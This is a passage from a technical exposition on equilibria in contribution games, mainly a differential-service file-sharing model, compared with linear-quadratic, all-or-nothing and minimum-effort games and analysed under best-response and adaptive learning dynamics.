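The model has no equilibrium in which some identical users contribute while others give nothing. For a contributor, b(T − d) must be greater than 1, so bT is also greater than 1. But the others' contributions to a player who gives nothing total T, so giving nothing is a best response only if bT is at most 1, which contradicts the first condition. A free rider has slightly more reason to contribute than a contributor does, because the total from the other players is slightly larger. A real network can contain both contributors and free riders because its users differ.

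Randomising adds no equilibria when α = 1. The others affect a player's payoff only through S, and in direct proportion to it, so a player who is unsure what they will give needs to know only the average amount. For any positive average, the payoff has a single peak, so one contribution is best and the player has no reason to mix. For B above 4, the only equilibria are therefore zero, the low equilibrium and the high equilibrium.

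The result depends on there being no limit to how much a user can gain from another user's files. In Tsai's version, a user can gain at most K from any one other user, however much that user offers. Suppose two people share files, b is 4.5 and K is about 2.98. In one equilibrium, both give 1.21. In another, one gives 1.25 and the other 1.125. The smaller contributor already gets the maximum from their partner, so they gain nothing by giving more. The larger contributor gets less than the maximum, but their partner offers so little that giving more would not raise their payoff. The smaller contributor's payoff is 1.85 and the larger contributor's is 1.56.

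Tsai proves that with two players such lopsided equilibria exist exactly when the cap is tight enough to remove the original high equilibrium but loose enough to leave the low one. The cap undoes complementarity in the range where a player can reach the maximum. In that range, the more its partner contributes, the less the player needs to contribute to reach the maximum, so its best response falls.

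### Steeper and gentler access rules

For other values of α, it helps to write x = d^α, so that access is x/(1+x). Differentiating the payoff with S held fixed, and then setting S = (N−1)d, gives

(1+x)² = αBx.

This is the earlier equation with αB in place of B. Its solutions are

x = [αB − 2 ± √(αB(αB − 4))]/2,

and the contribution is d = x^(1/α). Buragohain and colleagues give the same formula in a footnote, with the condition that αB must be at least 4. That condition is correct for the equation, but a solution need not be an equilibrium, as the case of α = 4 and B = 1.1 has already shown.

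To see when dropping out pays, start from the payoff −d + Bd × x/(1+x). The equation says that Bx equals (1+x)²/α, so the payoff at a solution is

d × ((1+x)/α − 1).

For α = 1 this is d², as before. For larger α it is negative whenever x is less than α − 1, and a player would then do better by giving nothing.

Passing this test is also enough. For α up to 1, a player's payoff against a given positive S has one peak, so every solution is a best response. For α above 1, access grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a player's payoff first falls below zero as its contribution rises from zero. If the others offer enough, the payoff then rises to a peak and falls again. The payoff at the low point is always negative, so a solution with a payoff of zero or more must be the peak, and no other contribution gives a higher payoff.

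In terms of access, the test requires a contributor to get through on at least a fraction (α−1)/α of its requests, which is a third for α = 1.5, half for α = 2 and three-quarters for α = 4. The same fraction appears in Tullock contests, where players exert effort to win a prize and each player's chance of winning is its own effort raised to a power r, divided by the sum of everybody's effort raised to their powers. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) shows that a contestant with an exponent r above 2 stays active only if its chance of winning is at least (r−1)/r. This is more than half, so at most one contestant can meet the condition, and if every exponent exceeds 2 the contest has no equilibrium without randomising. File sharers don't have this problem because one user's access takes nothing from another's, so all of them can get through on nine-tenths of their requests at once.

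The test removes most of the low solutions. The two values of x multiply to 1, so the lower is below 1 whenever αB exceeds 4. When α is 2 or more, α − 1 is at least 1, so the low solution always fails. When α is between 1 and 2, the low solution passes only if B is at most α/(α−1). With α = 1.5, for example, the low equilibrium exists only for B between 2.67 and 3.

The high solution always passes if α is 2 or less. Above 2 it passes only if

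B ≥ α/(α − 1),

which comes from putting x = α − 1 into the equation. This requirement is stricter than αB ≥ 4, as the table shows.

| α | Minimum B by the 4/α condition | Actual minimum B for a high equilibrium | Values of B with a separate low equilibrium | High equilibrium at B = 4.5 | Payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | above 8 | none | – |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | above 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
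| 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 to 3 | 2.74 | 7.35 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | none | 2.62 | 7.66 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.33 | none | 2.00 | 6.46 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.11 | none | 1.46 | 4.95 |

The error is easy to see in the last row, where the 4/α condition allows an equilibrium at B = 0.5. At that value, even a user with full access would get back only half of what it contributed, so no group could gain from sharing. The corrected minimum stays above 1, however steep the rule is.

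The exact form of p(d) can change which equilibria exist, although Buragohain and colleagues claim that it makes no qualitative difference. Zero is always an equilibrium and a high one exists whenever B is large enough, but for the four sharers the low equilibrium is gone by α = 1.5.

A jump in the best response takes its place. When α = 2, a player gives nothing as long as bS is below 2, and at 2 is indifferent between giving nothing and giving one unit. Giving an amount in between is never optimal. For the four sharers, the jump comes when the others give 0.44 each, and the best-response curve goes from below the 45-degree line to above it without touching it.

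At the jump there is an equilibrium in which players randomise, a kind that Buragohain and colleagues exclude. Each of the four sharers gives one unit with probability 0.44 and nothing otherwise. The others' offers are then worth 2 on average, so each player is indifferent between giving one unit and giving nothing, and earns zero on average. More generally, for α above 1, players contribute (α−1)^(1/α) with probability α/((α−1)B) and nothing otherwise. That probability is below 1 only when B exceeds α/(α−1), so for α between 1 and 2 this equilibrium appears just as the low one disappears.

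A steep rule sustains sharing at values of B only a little above 1, where a group gets nothing under the smooth rule. But it also gives nearly full access to anyone who contributes somewhat more than D₀, so users have little reason to contribute beyond that point. This is why contributions in the table rise with α at first and then fall. Among the listed rules, the four sharers do best under α = 2, earning 7.66 each, almost twice what they earn under α = 1.

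### How far the high equilibrium falls short

Even the high equilibrium leaves a great deal of welfare unclaimed. Tsai proves that under access rules with diminishing returns, an equal division of a given total contribution serves the group at least as well as any unequal one, so it is enough to compare common contributions. With α = 1, a common contribution of d earns each player

−d + Bd²/(1+d),

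and this grows with d at the rate B − 1 − B/(1+d)². For any B of at least 4, the rate is positive from about d = 0.15 onward and approaches B − 1. The payoff therefore keeps rising beyond the high equilibrium and has no maximum. The four sharers earn 4 each when they give 2, but they would earn 30.9 each by giving 10 and 346 by giving 100.

At the high equilibrium the rate is exactly 1 + d, which is 3 for the four sharers. If one of them contributes one more unit, the extra access that person gains just covers the unit's cost, and the other three gain a total of 3, which the contributor ignores. In a better equilibrium d is higher, so each contributor ignores a larger benefit.

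With no maximum benefit, the ratio of the best possible welfare to that of the best equilibrium is infinite, as much because the model assumes that sharers always gain from more files as because of their incentives. Tsai's cap on the benefit makes the ratio finite. If each of the four sharers can gain at most 10 from any other, the group does best when everyone gives 7.55 and earns 22.5, between five and six times the equilibrium payoff of 4. With a cap of 100 the ratio is 58, and Tsai shows that it grows without limit as the cap rises. With a cap of 2 the best equilibrium achieves the best possible welfare, because sharers who give 2 units each already get the maximum benefit from one another.

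The designer can also raise contributions by raising the reference amount D₀. The equilibrium values of d, the contribution as a multiple of D₀, don't depend on D₀, so actual contributions rise in proportion to it. If D₀ is 20 MB a week, the four sharers give 40 MB each at the high equilibrium. Raising D₀ to 100 MB raises their contributions to 200 MB each and multiplies their payoffs by five. In the uncapped model, the designer could keep raising D₀ indefinitely, though real users would run out of disk space or of interest in more files. The low equilibrium also rises, from 10 MB to 50 MB, so a contribution that was above it before the change can be below it afterward.

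## Exact solutions for three other payoff rules

The differential-service game has three equilibria because of the shape of its best-response curve, and other payoff rules give curves of other shapes. In the linear-quadratic, all-or-nothing and minimum-effort games, as in the differential-service game, higher contributions by others never weaken a player's reason to contribute, and nobody's contribution harms anyone else. But the linear-quadratic game has one equilibrium, the all-or-nothing game has three, and the minimum-effort game has infinitely many.

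### The linear-quadratic game

A player who contributes x_i in this game earns

u_i = a·x_i − x_i²/2 + k·x_i·S,

where S is again the sum of the others' contributions, and a and k are positive. The first term is a reward of a per unit, whatever the others do. The second is the cost, which rises faster and faster instead of staying at 1 per unit. The third is the benefit from the others' contributions. As in file sharing, it depends on what they offer and on the player's own contribution, but here access is proportional to that contribution and has no upper limit. Corbo, Calvó-Armengol and Parkes (2006), in *A Study of Nash Equilibrium in Contribution Games for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, use this rule with a = 1 to model how much bandwidth people provide to a file-sharing network.

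The payoff changes with x_i at the rate a − x_i + kS, so the best response is a + kS. Since this is at least a, there is no equilibrium at zero. If everybody contributes x, then S = (N−1)x, and solving x = a + (N−1)kx gives

x = a/(1 − (N−1)k),

provided (N−1)k is below 1. Contributions are strict complements, so there are no unequal equilibria, and randomising adds none, for the same reason as in the differential-service game with α = 1.

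With a = 1, N = 5 and k = 0.1, each player contributes 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A player at its best response earns half the square of its contribution, which here is 1.39.

The group could do better. If everyone contributes x, each earns ax − x²/2 + (N−1)kx², which peaks at

x = a/(1 − 2(N−1)k).

In the example, the group does best when each player contributes 5 units, three times the equilibrium contribution, and each then earns 2.5. The two formulas differ only by the factor of 2. When all players contribute x, the others' contributions add (N−1)kx to what a player's next unit is worth to that player. The unit is also worth (N−1)kx to the others, which the player ignores but the group total includes. If all five agreed on 5 units, one who cut back to 3 would earn 4.5 instead of 2.5. A subsidy of 2 per unit, equal to each unit's value to the other four players when all contribute 5, would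 make 5 the best response, leaving aside who pays for it.

The game has only one equilibrium, despite the complementarity, because the best-response curve is a straight line with a slope of (N−1)k, or 0.4 in the example. It starts above the 45-degree line and crosses it once. Complementarity raises each player's contribution from the 1 unit they would give alone to 1.67 units.

The effect grows with the number of players. With a and k unchanged, nine players contribute 5 each and ten contribute 10 each. With eleven, the slope reaches 1 and everybody wants to give one unit more than the others, so the line never meets the 45-degree line and the game has no equilibrium. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, prove a more general version of this condition, which also applies when players affect one another unequally, as in a network. The marginal payoff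 must fall fast enough with a player's own contribution to outweigh the complementarity.

Beyond that limit, the formula for x gives a meaningless number, such as −2 for sixteen players. If contributions are capped at, say, 20 units, the sixteen players do have an equilibrium, again only one, in which everyone gives 20. This is also the best outcome for the group, because the common payoff keeps rising with x once (N−1)k is 1/2 or more.

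The reward a affects the equilibria even when it is small. Without it, the best response is kS, and if (N−1)k is below 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute zero. If (N−1)k is exactly 1, the best response to any common contribution is to match it, so every common contribution is an equilibrium.

### All or nothing

In the next game, each of N players either contributes or stays out. If m players contribute, each of them gets

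vm/N − c,

and the rest get nothing and pay nothing. Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2015), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in spatially structured populations*, call a benefit that only contributors can use a club good. Their example is cooperative hunting, where the meat goes to the animals that joined the hunt. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, describe a wider class, "games with participation synergies", in which staying out always pays the same and joining pays more as more players join.

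Take N = 10 and v = 10, so that each of m contributors gets m − c. If nobody else contributes, a player who contributes gets 1 − c, so zero contribution is an equilibrium when c is at least 1. If everybody contributes, each player gets 10 − c and would get 0 by leaving, so full contribution is an equilibrium when c is at most 10. Both are equilibria at c = 4, where each player gets 6 under full contribution, and at c = 7, where each gets 3. In general, both equilibria exist when c lies between v/N and v. Contributing is dominant below that range, and staying out is dominant above it.

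As in the differential-service game, no equilibrium has some players contributing with probability 1 and others with probability 0. If m contributors at least break even, a non-contributor would gain by joining them.

There is a third equilibrium, in which everyone randomises. Suppose each player contributes with probability q. A player who contributes then expects 1 + (N−1)q contributors, counting itself, and is indifferent between joining and staying out if v(1 + (N−1)q)/N = c. Solving for q gives

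q = (Nc/v − 1)/(N−1).

With the numbers above, q is 1/3 when the cost is 4 and 2/3 when it is 7. Players expect to earn zero in this equilibrium, the same as if nobody contributed. The argument that rules out unequal contributions under strict complements also rules out mixed equilibria in which players use unequal probabilities.

The formula makes more sense as a threshold than as a prediction of behaviour. At a cost of 4, a player does better by contributing if they expect more than three of the nine others to contribute. At a cost of 7, they need to expect more than six. As a prediction, the formula looks backwards, because the probability of contributing rises with the cost.

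Total welfare is m(m − c), which is negative with fewer than c contributors and positive with more. With a cost of 4, two contributors lose 4 between them, four break even, and ten gain 60. With a cost of 7, four contributors lose 12 between them, and the total rises above zero only with the eighth. A group that starts with no contributors and adds one at a time therefore passes through a range where contributors lose money.

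### Who gets the benefit

The number of equilibria depends on whether outsiders share the benefit. If all ten players received m, whether or not they contributed, joining would add 1 to a player's benefit and cost the player 4, so everyone would stay out. This is the linear public goods game with a yes-or-no choice. Peña and colleagues also consider charity goods, which only non-contributors can use, as when sterile worker insects raise a queen's brood. Staying out is even more attractive with a charity good, so zero contributors is again the only equilibrium.

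*An Experimental Investigation of Excludable Public Goods* (Swope, 2002) makes the same change to the ordinary linear game by excluding anyone who gives less than a set minimum. This turns it into a coordination game with several Pareto-ranked equilibria. But exclusion lowers total welfare if the good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for others. Suppose six of the ten players contribute, at a cost of 4 each. Total welfare is 36 if everyone can use the good but only 12 if non-contributors can't, because each of the four non-contributors loses a benefit of 6 and nobody gains. If all ten contribute, nobody is excluded and the rule doesn't reduce welfare.

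Under a threshold rule, each contributor gets 10 if at least five of the ten players contribute, and nothing otherwise. The cost of contributing is still 4. Everyone contributing and no one contributing are again equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance that at least four of the nine others contribute must be 0.4, which happens when q is about 0.35.

Peña and Nöldeke point out that if everybody received the 10 once five players had contributed, a player would gain by contributing only if exactly four others did. Exactly five contributors is therefore an equilibrium, because each of the five is needed and a sixth would pay 4 without gaining anything. The contributors earn 6 each and the other players earn 10 each. Full contribution is no longer an equilibrium, but nobody contributing still is.

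### Minimum effort

A sea wall protects the land behind it only up to the height of its lowest section. If each household builds one section, all of them benefit from the lowest height, and each pays for its own. In the minimum-effort game, a player whose effort is e_i gets

min(e_1, …, e_N) − c·e_i,

with c between 0 and 1. The rule comes from a 1983 model by the economist John Bryant, in which output depends on the smallest input, and Cooper and John use it as an example of coordination failure.

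Suppose c is 0.4 and everyone chooses an effort of 5, so each player earns 3. A player who raises their effort to 6 pays another 0.4, but the minimum stays at 5, so they earn 2.6. A player who cuts their effort to 4 saves 0.4, but the minimum falls by 1, so they earn 2.4. The same argument works at every common effort level and for any number of players, as Goeree and Holt (2005) explain in *An experimental study of costly coordination*. If players can choose any effort in a range, there are infinitely many equilibria. If they can choose only whole numbers from 1 to 7, there are seven equilibria without randomising. All players choose the same effort in each of these equilibria, because anyone above the lowest effort could cut back to it and save the extra cost without lowering the minimum.

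Solving V₁(d, d) = 0 finds none of these equilibria. Another unit of effort raises a player's payoff by 1 − c below the others' effort level and lowers it by c above that level, so the marginal payoff is never zero. The best response to a common effort d is d itself, so the best-response curve lies on the 45-degree line. Cooper and John prove that if the curve follows this line over some interval and spillovers are positive, every point of the interval is an equilibrium and welfare rises along it. Here each player earns (1 − c)e at a common effort of e, so all of them prefer the highest effort available.

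In Bryant's version, each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, so the equilibria have an upper limit. For example, if effort e lowers a player's payoff by e²/20, another unit lowers it by about e/10, which is less than 1 only while e is below 10. Every common effort from 0 to 10 is then an equilibrium. Above 10, a player gains by cutting back. The highest equilibrium is also the best common effort for the group, and each player earns 5 there.

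Neither the cost of effort, c, nor the size of the group changes the set of equilibria as long as c stays between 0 and 1, although Goeree and Holt note that one would expect more effort when c is low and the group is small. The cost does change how much a player loses by misjudging the others. With c at 0.25, a player loses 0.25 by choosing one unit of effort too many and 0.75 by choosing one too few, and with c at 0.75 these losses are reversed. This matters when players make occasional mistakes.

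The game also has mixed equilibria, in which all players choose between the same two efforts. For a low effort L and a high effort H, the extra H − L pays off only if all the others also choose H. A player is therefore indifferent when the chance of that equals c:

q^(N−1) = c, or q = c^(1/(N−1)),

where q is the probability that each player chooses H. Seven effort levels make 21 pairs, each with its own equilibrium of this kind. Its expected payoff is the same as if everyone chose L for certain, so randomising gains the players nothing over the lower effort. As in the all-or-nothing game, a higher cost goes with a higher q, a property that Goeree and Holt call perverse.

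Suppose ten players may choose only an effort of 0 or 10, and c is 0.4. The best equilibrium without randomising is for everyone to choose 10 and earn 6, and the worst is for everyone to choose 0 and earn 0, exactly as in the all-or-nothing game with a cost of 4. The games differ in their payoffs when only some players contribute. In the all-or-nothing game, a player gains by contributing only if they expect each of the others to contribute with a probability above 1/3. Here that probability must be above 0.4^(1/9), or about 0.90, because a single effort of 0 removes the benefit for everyone.

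### The four games compared

Cooper and John showed that interior equilibria are inefficient. Their result applies to the linear-quadratic game and to the positive equilibria of the differential-service game, so in both games the group could do better than even the best equilibrium. In the other two games, the best equilibrium is also the best possible outcome, so the group's only problem is reaching it.

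The table covers the linear-quadratic game for (N−1)k below 1, the all-or-nothing game for c between v/N and v, and the minimum-effort game for c between 0 and 1. The differential-service game has α = 1 and B above 4.

| Game | Payoff | Number of equilibria | Equilibrium contributions | Welfare ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential service | −d + bS × d/(1+d) | Three | 0 and [B − 2 ± √(B(B−4))]/2 | High, then low, then zero; more than the high equilibrium would be better still |
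| Linear-quadratic | ax − x²/2 + kxS | One | a/(1 − (N−1)k) | Nothing to rank; a higher common contribution would be better |
| All or nothing | vm/N − c for contributors, 0 for others | Three, one of them mixed | None, all, or each with probability (Nc/v − 1)/(N−1) | All is best; none and the mixed equilibrium both pay 0 |
| Minimum effort | Lowest effort − c × own effort | One for every possible effort level, plus mixed ones | Any common effort e | Rises with e; each player earns (1 − c)e |

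## Repeated best responses and starting points

Predicting which equilibrium a group will reach requires a rule for how its members change their contributions. The oldest rule is best-response dynamics, which Cournot used in 1838 to study competing firms. In each round, every player chooses the best response to what the others did in the previous round.

Suppose the four file sharers, with B = 4.5, all start at the same contribution d. They face the same situation, so their contributions stay equal. In the next round each contributes √(4.5d) − 1, or zero if that is negative.

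| Round | Start at 0.6 | Start at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.97 | 0 |

The group that starts at 0.6 moves towards the high equilibrium, while the group that starts at 0.4 stops contributing in the fourth round. They diverge because the low equilibrium, 0.5, lies between their starting points. Between 0.5 and 2, the best-response curve is above the 45-degree line, so contributions rise each round. Below 0.5, the curve is below the line, so contributions shrink.

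### The slope test

An equilibrium is locally stable if play that starts close enough to it returns to it. If everyone is a small distance e from an equilibrium, they will be about s × e from it in the next round, where s is the slope of the best-response curve at the equilibrium. The gap therefore closes if s is below 1 and widens if s is above 1.

In the differential-service game with α = 1, the slope of √(Bd) − 1 is B/(2√(Bd)). At an equilibrium √(Bd) equals 1 + d, and B equals (1+d)²/d, so the slope is

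s = (1 + d)/(2d).

The slope is below 1 exactly when d is above 1. When B exceeds 4, the product of the low and high equilibria is 1, so the high one is above 1 and stable, and the low one is below 1 and unstable. With B = 4.5, the slope is 0.75 at the high equilibrium and 1.5 at the low one.

That calculation assumes all players move together, but they may also move apart. With two players, each responds only to the other, so deviations of e₁ and e₂ become s × e₂ and s × e₁. These deviations shrink if s is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, whether they are equal or opposite. Buragohain and colleagues apply this test.

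With N players, each one's deviation in the next round is s times the average deviation of the others. If all deviate equally, deviations are multiplied by s each round, as before. If the deviations sum to zero across the group, the others' average is −e/(N−1) for a player who is off by e, so the factor is −s/(N−1). This is never larger in size than s, so the condition for stability is the same for any number of players. For the four sharers, differences between players shrink to a quarter of their size each round near the high equilibrium, and to half even near the low one. For the same s, they shrink faster in larger groups.

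The zero equilibrium passes the test too, because the best-response curve is flat there. Four sharers who each give less than about 0.22 will all give nothing in the next round.

### Which starts lead where

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which play ends at that equilibrium. *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues, 2024) studies the sizes of these basins in randomly generated games where best-response play always ends at an equilibrium and the starting point determines which one. For file sharers who start with equal contributions, the basin of zero is everything below the low equilibrium, and the basin of the high equilibrium is everything above the low one.

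Buragohain and colleagues' claim that the equilibrium with better welfare "will be realized" is therefore true only if play starts above the low equilibrium. Their conclusion that the stable equilibrium is also the desirable one depends on leaving zero out of the list of equilibria.

Most of their simulations could not have revealed the problem. In the convergence runs they report, users start with an average contribution of 1, which for identical users is above the low equilibrium whenever B is above 4. They mention that very small starting contributions led to collapse, but do not show those runs.

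Barthel and Hoffman (2021) note in *On the Existence of Stable Equilibria in Monotone Games* that when a game has several equilibria, none of them can attract play from every starting point. A group that starts exactly at one of the others stays there. For example, a new file-sharing network starts with nobody sharing anything, and if that is an equilibrium, the network will stay there.

An established network can also fall into the wrong basin if its designer raises the reference amount D₀ too far at once. If the four sharers have settled at 40 MB a week and D₀ goes from 20 MB to 100 MB, their contributions fall to 0.4 of the reference amount. Best responses then take them to zero in four rounds, as in the table. Raising D₀ to anything less than 80 MB would have kept them above the low equilibrium. The designer could still reach 100 MB by first raising D₀ to 60 MB, waiting until contributions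 settle at 120 MB, and then raising it again.

The other games divide their starting points differently. In the linear-quadratic game with a = 1, N = 5 and k = 0.1, the slope is 0.4 everywhere. A group that starts at zero gives 1, then 1.4, then 1.56, and approaches 1.67, as it would from any other start. In the all-or-nothing game with ten players and a cost of 4, everyone ends up contributing if four or more start by contributing, and nobody does if two or fewer start. (With three, it depends on what indifferent players do.)

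In the minimum-effort game, the best response to any common effort is to match it, so a group that starts at equal efforts stays there. If three or more players start at different efforts and move simultaneously, they all reach the lowest starting effort within two rounds. If they take turns and the lowest player goes first, that player rises to the second-lowest effort and the rest settle there. Best responses alone never raise the group above that level, although everyone would prefer a higher common effort.

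### Speed, and the case of B = 4

Convergence slows as B approaches 4, because the slopes at both positive equilibria approach 1. The last column of the table shows about how many rounds a small gap from the high equilibrium takes to shrink to a hundredth of its size.

| B | Low equilibrium | Slope there | High equilibrium | Slope there | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.01 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 95 |
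| 4.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 16 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 2.37 | 3.73 | 0.63 | 10 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 6.96 | 12.92 | 0.54 | 7 |

Buragohain and colleagues saw the same slowdown in their simulations. With a larger B, the group reaches the high equilibrium from lower starts and gets there sooner. But the slope never falls below one half, so even in a very large network each round closes at most about half of a small gap.

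At B = 4 the only positive equilibrium is 1, and the slope there is exactly 1. Buragohain and colleagues call this equilibrium neutral, meaning that deviations neither grow nor shrink. That is correct for the straight-line approximation but not for the game itself. The best response is 2√d − 1 (or zero where this is negative), which falls short of d by

d − (2√d − 1) = (√d − 1)².

This is positive for every d except 1, so contributions fall in every round unless the group is at 1 or has already reached zero. A group that starts above 1 comes down to 1 and stops there, while one that starts below 1 falls to zero.

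Groups also converge to it very slowly. A group that starts at 2 needs about 400 rounds to come within 0.01 of the equilibrium. With B = 4.5, a group that starts the same distance above the high equilibrium needs 15. Groups that start just below can also collapse slowly. With B = 4, sharers who start at 0.9 still give 0.79 after twenty rounds and don't reach zero until the 34th, so for a long time an observer could easily think they had settled.

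Under slightly stronger assumptions than those of their main result, Barthel and Hoffman show that when a game has two equilibria, exactly one is locally stable. At B = 4 the equilibria are 0 and 1, and only 0 is stable.

### Uneven starts

If the players start with different contributions, the outcome can depend on the order in which they move. Suppose Ann and Bob share files. Each unit one contributes is worth 4.5 to the other, so B is again 4.5. Ann starts at 0.9 and Bob at 0.2.

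If they move simultaneously, Ann responds to Bob's 0.2 by giving nothing, while Bob responds to Ann's 0.9 by giving 1.01. In the next round Ann gives 1.13 and Bob gives nothing. They continue to take turns making the larger contribution, which climbs towards 2. Eventually each alternates between 0 and 2, with one giving 2 while the other gives nothing. Whoever gives 2 gains access to an empty pool and loses 2, so on average each loses 1 a round, which is worse than if neither shared anything.

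Milgrom and Roberts object that best-response dynamics attribute "extreme foolishness" to players, who can repeat such a cycle forever without noticing that they keep making the same wrong forecast. Olszewski shows that in finite two-player games with complements, the players' lower contributions in any two-round cycle form an equilibrium, and so do their higher ones. In this example, both players contribute zero in one equilibrium and 2 in the other.

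If Ann and Bob take turns, the cycle disappears. If Ann moves first, she responds to Bob's 0.2 by quitting, and Bob then quits too. If Bob moves first, he responds to Ann's 0.9 by giving 1.01, she responds with 1.13, and their contributions rise to the high equilibrium. The first mover's starting contribution has no effect, because that player replaces it before the other responds to it.

Adjusting in small steps also breaks the cycle. Suppose Ann and Bob each close a tenth of the gap between their current contribution and their best response in every round. Ann's contribution falls as Bob's rises, and after eight rounds both are above 0.5 and then climb to the high equilibrium. If Ann had started at 0.7 instead, both would have been below 0.5 after five rounds and then drifted to zero.

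| Start (Ann, Bob) | Simultaneous moves | Ann first | Bob first | A tenth of the gap each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | Alternate between 0 and 2 | Zero | High | High |
| 0.7, 0.2 | Alternate between 0 and 2 | Zero | High | Zero |

Contributions can still alternate when players move most, but not all, of the way to their best responses each round. For example, if Ann and Bob start from 0.9 and 0.2 and close nine-tenths of the gap each round, they end up alternating between about 0.12 and 1.23.

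Chance can also break the cycle. Suppose each player independently has the same chance of forgetting to adjust in a given round. Sooner or later, only one of them will adjust. If it is the player giving nothing, that player matches the other's 2 and they reach the high equilibrium. If it is the player giving 2, that player stops giving and both give nothing. From the cycle, the two outcomes are equally likely.

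A larger group is less prone to alternate, because each player responds to the total from several others. Suppose one of the four sharers starts at 2 and the other three start at zero. If all four move simultaneously, in the first round the player who started at 2 drops to zero, while the other three start giving 0.73 each. By the fourth round all four are above 0.5, and the group then reaches the high equilibrium. If the player who started at 2 had moved first and alone, that player would have dropped to zero before the others moved, leaving them no contribution to respond to.

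The order does not matter if all players start above the low equilibrium or all start below it. If they start above it, they end at the high equilibrium. A second group, in which everyone starts at the first group's lowest contribution, climbs to the high equilibrium, and because of complementarity the first group's contributions never fall below the second's. A third group, in which everyone starts at the first group's highest contribution, bounds the first group's contributions from above in the same way. If all players start below the low equilibrium, they end at zero by the same comparison.

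Vives and Vravosinos report a related condition for all supermodular games with continuous payoffs. Simultaneous best responses converge steadily to an equilibrium if, at the start, either no player wants to move down or no player wants to move up. Ann and Bob's starting point doesn't meet this condition, because she wants to give less and he wants to give more.

### Learning from payoffs alone

To best respond, players must know how their payoffs depend on what everyone gives. Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2018) study players who observe only their own payoffs in *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games*. Each player randomly tries giving slightly more or slightly less, then moves further in that direction if the payoff rises and the other way if it falls. The step is proportional to the change in payoff and to the player's current contribution, so players who give little make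 small moves.

With strategic complements, this process cannot settle at an unstable equilibrium, and it almost always converges to a stable one. Among other conditions, this theorem requires that players want to give something when nobody else does. The linear-quadratic game meets this condition because of its reward a, but the differential-service game does not, since the first player to share gets nothing back.

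The average direction of movement shows what difference that makes. If all four sharers give d, each contribution changes on average in proportion to

d × (4.5d/(1+d)² − 1).

This is positive between 0.5 and 2, and negative between 0 and 0.5 and above 2. So when sharers start equal, their contributions under this rule also shrink if they start below the low equilibrium and grow if they start just above it.

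### What holds for all adaptive learning

Results about one adjustment rule may not hold for another, and nobody knows exactly how real players adjust. Milgrom and Roberts therefore study what a very broad class of rules has in common. They call a process adaptive if players eventually abandon choices that they cannot justify by recent experience. More exactly, for every round T there must be a later round after which each player's choice always lies between the lowest and highest sensible responses to the others' contributions since T. A response is sensible if no other choice would do better against everything from the lowest to the highest contributions that the others have made since T.

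Best-response dynamics, Bayesian learning, and fictitious play are all adaptive in this sense. In Bayesian learning, players start with beliefs about one another and update them by the rules of probability. In fictitious play, they respond to the average of the others' past actions. If players occasionally experiment, the results still hold in rounds when nobody experiments.

For games with complements, Milgrom and Roberts prove that every adaptive process ends up between the smallest and largest equilibria. The proof uses the same falling and rising sequences that find those two equilibria. Once players no longer give more than a certain term of the falling sequence, recent play gives them no reason to exceed the next term, so they eventually stop exceeding that one too.

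When there is only one equilibrium, the two bounds coincide and every adaptive process converges to it. This is the case when B is below 4, where the sharers' contributions go to zero. When B is above 4, the bounds are zero and the high equilibrium, and the theorem allows any behavior between them, including collapse to zero, convergence to the high equilibrium, and Ann and Bob's endless alternation.

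In Milgrom and Roberts's model of a firm, several managers make separate decisions, but their interests don't conflict because all of them want the highest profit. If there is a single equilibrium, adaptive behaviour takes them to the optimum without explicit coordination, but if there are several, it may leave them at an inferior one.

Fictitious play shows how loose the bounds are. If Ann and Bob treat their starting contributions as the first observation, fictitious play takes them from (0.9, 0.2) to the high equilibrium and from (0.7, 0.2) to zero, as gradual adjustment does. But it is extremely slow, because each new round changes the average of past contributions by less than the round before. Near the high equilibrium, the number of rounds played must grow sixteenfold to halve the remaining gap.

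Fictitious play may not converge in every game of this type. According to *Preference graphs* (2025), Milgrom and Roberts conjectured that natural rules such as fictitious play converge under a weaker form of complementarity. A later argument by Berger supports the conjecture for some two-player games, but the argument does not extend to games where one player has four choices and the other has five.

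### Bounds that use the starting point

Milgrom and Roberts's bounds are wide partly because they must hold for every starting point. Olszewski derives tighter bounds for simultaneous best responses from a given starting point, by taking the highest and lowest contributions that keep recurring and applying best responses to each until they settle. Play eventually stays between the two equilibria that result.

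If all sharers start above 0.5, both bounds equal the high equilibrium. Olszewski's bounds are also more informative than the general ones in the two-player minimum-effort game. If efforts can range from 0 to 1, the general bounds are 0 and 1, which rule out no effort level. Olszewski's bounds are the two players' starting efforts, so a pair who start at 0.6 and 0.8 never leave that range.

Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, finds the lowest and highest equilibria that a group can reach from a given start when players revise one at a time in any order. The group reaches the lowest if only players who want to give less revise at first, until none remain, and then only players who want to give more. Reversing the two phases gives the highest. Neary proves this for games with two choices per player and states that it extends to games with more than two ordered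 choices if best responses are unique.

Applying the procedure to Ann and Bob at (0.9, 0.2) gives two possible outcomes, zero contributions and the high equilibrium. If reductions come first, Ann stops contributing, then Bob does too, and neither wants to give more after that. If increases come first, Bob's increase starts the climb to the high equilibrium. The outcome therefore depends on who moves when, and the starting contributions alone do not determine it.

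Neary also proves that the range between the two equilibria never widens during play, even if players move simultaneously. Once best responses rule out an outcome, they cannot bring it back. At (0.9, 0.2), a single move by either player reduces the range to one equilibrium. But in the simultaneous cycle the range never narrows, so both outcomes stay possible while the cycle lasts.

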